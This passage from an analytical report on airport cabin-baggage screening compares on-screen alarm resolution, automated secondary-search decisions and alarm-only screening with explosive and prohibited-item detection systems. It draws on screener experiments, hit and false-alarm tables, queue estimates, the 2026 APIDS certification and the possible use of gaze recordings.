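Hättenschwiler and colleagues ran two experiments with screeners from two international airports, comparing on-screen resolution, in which the screener judges the machine's alarms, with an automated decision and with no automation. The automated decision led to the best explosives detection by screener and machine together. It also produced slightly more false alarms, but the researchers considered the rate acceptable for an airport. With automated explosives detection, screeners with less than a year in the job became much better at detecting both complete explosive devices and explosive material alone. More experienced screeners improved only on the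 material, because they already detected the devices well.

Huegli tested 122 screeners with three simulated EDSCB. The experiment led to the rule of thumb that screeners should receive clear instructions on how to respond to a machine's alarms if fewer than half of those alarms are correct. CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every bag with an alarm to secondary search.

This rule would apply to almost any machine at a checkpoint. CASRA estimates that 1–2% of the images screeners see contain a simulated explosive, from threat image projection or a covert test. If the share is 2%, a machine that marks 80% of these explosives would need a false alarm rate of 1.6% or less for at least half of its alarms to be correct (0.02 × 0.80 / 0.98). At the 5% false alarm rate expected of CT-based systems, only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct.

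The results for bombs inside electronic devices favour an automated decision more strongly. Huegli and colleagues gave two groups of screeners a simulated explosive detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB) that put red frames on 75% of the bombs. The group that saw the devices in trays dismissed 42% of the correct alarms and cleared 60% of the unmarked bombs. The group that saw them inside bags dismissed 54% and cleared 82%. The researchers did not record gaze.

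The table uses these rates, and the published rates for harmless bags, for all three workflows. It assumes screeners would judge the images they see the same way under each workflow.

| | Bombs sent to secondary search (of 100) | Harmless items sent to secondary search (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| **Devices in trays** | | |
| On-screen resolution | 54 | 9 |
| Automated decision | 85 | 17 |
| Alarm-only screening | 44 | 1 |
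| **Devices in bags** | | |
| On-screen resolution | 39 | 3 |
| Automated decision | 80 | 12 |
| Alarm-only screening | 35 | 1 |

(Harmless items are trays in the upper half and bags in the lower half.)

The automated decision stops over 30 more bombs per hundred than on-screen resolution, compared with two more threats in the letter illustration. It also requires about eight more searches for every hundred harmless items. Even if the extra work made secondary search a third less effective, the automated decision would still find more bombs.

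Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners missed most of the unmarked bombs because they relied too much on the machine, but this is uncertain. Among screeners who saw the devices in trays, the unaided group found fewer bombs than the aided group, so its hit rate must have been below about 54%. The aided group found 40% of the unmarked bombs, which may be only slightly worse than screeners do on their own. No unaided group saw devices in bags, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 82% miss rate there was due to the machine.

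A comparison outside this line of research gives the same order. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* gives counts of the decisions that security inspectors and a contraband detection model made on 33,819 images, with an expert's later judgement as the standard. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Rule for stopping an item | Correctly stopped (of 8,627) | Wrongly stopped (of 25,192) |
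|---|---|---|
| The inspector objects | 90% | 5% |
| The machine objects | 96% | 20% |
| Both object | 86% | 2% |
| Either objects | 100% | 23% |

Stopping a bag only when both the inspector and the machine flag it resembles alarm-only screening, while stopping it when either flags it resembles an automated decision. The 100% figure is unrealistically high because the counts include no threats that both missed. Just over a quarter of the images should have led to a stop, so the image set does not represent ordinary cabin baggage. The comparison also leaves out any effect the marks would have on the inspectors' decisions.

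Adrian Schwaninger co-authored all three studies of airport screeners. He has chaired CASRA, which sells training software for screeners and so has an interest in people continuing to inspect images. That interest could explain why the researchers recommend that screeners continue to inspect every image, but it would not explain why they also want to take the decision about alarms away from screeners. Independent replication would still be useful.

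After their experiment on miscues, Huegli and colleagues again recommended sending every bag with an alarm to secondary search. In December 2025, CASRA instead recommended, based on the same experiment, instructing screeners to inspect the whole image whenever there is an alarm. This instruction is worth giving at airports that keep on-screen resolution, but it works only if screeners follow it and recognise what they see. Secondary search depends on neither condition, provided that somebody opens the bag.

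### Hand searches and queues

If the decision is automated, the airport has to search every harmless bag the machine marks. Some EDSCB that met the European standard had a false alarm rate of about 20%, and CASRA considers it impractical to send 20% of all bags to secondary search.

Suppose a lane handles 200 bags an hour and one person does all the secondary searches, at two minutes per bag. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the machine sends ten bags an hour to secondary search, which takes 20 minutes. At 20%, it sends 40 bags, which takes 80 minutes. If screeners stop another ten bags themselves, even a false alarm rate of 10% fills the whole hour with searches, and any brief run of alarms creates a queue that never clears. The airport then needs a second person at secondary search, or passengers will wait for their bags.

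Sterchi and Schwaninger simulated these effects on a computer, varying the machine's false alarm rate, the screeners' experience and the time needed for trace detection. According to CASRA, they simulated 38,400 hours of screening, which would take about six years at a single checkpoint. They found that an airport could test every alarmed bag for traces of explosives, without extra staff or slower lanes, if the false alarm rate was around 5%.

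Huegli and colleagues cite the simulation to argue that airports could also resolve APIDS alarms in secondary search without more staff, but the simulation dealt only with explosives detection. If an EDSCB and an APIDS each raise false alarms on 5% of harmless bags, independently of each other, almost 10% of harmless bags will have an alarm. A swab for explosives also cannot show whether a framed object is a knife, so somebody has to open the bag or study the image.

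One compromise is to send all bags with an explosives alarm to secondary search and let screeners resolve gun and knife alarms on the screen. Screeners can usually recognise a framed gun more easily than explosive material, so they would probably dismiss fewer correct alarms. But they could still miss a second threat outside the frame, as they can whenever they resolve an alarm on the screen.

Letting passengers leave their electronic devices in their bags offsets some of the extra work, because they unpack faster and use fewer trays. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend allowing this with EDSCB that meet the European standard, provided that every bag with an alarm goes to secondary search.

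### Frankfurt and the April 2026 certification

In January 2026 the airport operator Fraport announced that APIDS was in use in all of Frankfurt Airport's terminals, after tests supported by the European Union. Passenger Terminal Today reports that the German interior ministry defined the certification requirements with the Federal Police. Staff make the final decision about detected items, but the article doesn't specify whether they also look at images without an alarm, so this could be either on-screen resolution or alarm-only screening.

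Smiths Detection (2026), which makes the CT scanners used in Frankfurt, announced in April that the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) had certified its APIDS for use with one of the company's CT scanners. The certificate confirms that the system meets the first ECAC/EU performance standard for APIDS. The Netherlands and Germany had already approved the system nationally.

According to the company, the certification "clears the way for alarm-only screening", in which operators skip the routine review of images. SecurityWorldMarket's *Smiths receives civil aviation approval for AI baggage screening* (2026) repeats the announcement almost word for word, so it is not independent confirmation. The announcement doesn't include a hit rate or a false alarm rate, so an airport cannot use it to estimate how many threats would pass unseen. It also doesn't name any airport where screeners have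 stopped viewing images that trigger no alarm.

Four years earlier, CASRA's *News & Newsletter* had described such screening as a future possibility for at least some baggage. Its appeal is that finding one more threat among the unmarked bags takes a lot of work. In the earlier example of 10,000 bags, ten contain a threat, and the machine marks 80% of the threats and 10% of the harmless bags. That leaves 8,993 bags without an alarm, two of which contain a threat. If screeners find 56% of unmarked threats, they have to view about 8,000 images to find one, which takes nearly nine hours at four seconds per image.

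With a machine that marks 95% of the threats, it takes about 36 hours. As machines improve, airports will find it harder to justify having screeners view every image, even though each threat that gets through is just as dangerous. Moving the screeners to secondary search would not make up for the loss. If the machine marks 80 of 100 threats, opening every bag with an alarm could raise the number found only from 78 to 80, because no one would check the 20 bags with unmarked threats.

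### What gaze recordings can contribute

Gaze recordings can help an airport choose between on-screen resolution and an automated decision, because screeners view every image in both. If screeners look carefully at the framed object and still dismiss correct alarms, more time on the image is unlikely to help, and sending the bag to secondary search is better. If they barely look at the object because most alarms are false, reducing false alarms might solve part of the problem.

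When the decision is automated, screeners might pay less attention to marked images because they know a colleague will check those bags. This would do little harm if the colleague opens each bag, but more if the colleague only swabs it. Gaze recordings would show whether screeners use the time they save to search unmarked images more thoroughly, but not how well the colleague searches the marked bags.

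In an alarm-only lane, gaze recordings cover only the images with an alarm. In the example with 10,000 bags, eight of the 1,007 images with an alarm would contain a threat, so threats would be about eight times as common as among all bags. People search more thoroughly when targets are more common, and screeners would also have fewer images to search. Their gaze might therefore show better coverage and fewer search errors than in an ordinary lane, even while the lane as a whole missed more threats.

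Detection in bags that nobody views depends on the machine alone, and only tests of the machine can measure how many threats it misses. To estimate how much detection it loses by not having people view these bags, an airport could show screeners a random sample of the images without an alarm, including some with projected threats that the machine had failed to mark. The screeners' hit rate on those threats would show what share of the machine's misses people could have caught, and their gaze would show whether they overlooked the rest or failed to recognise them.
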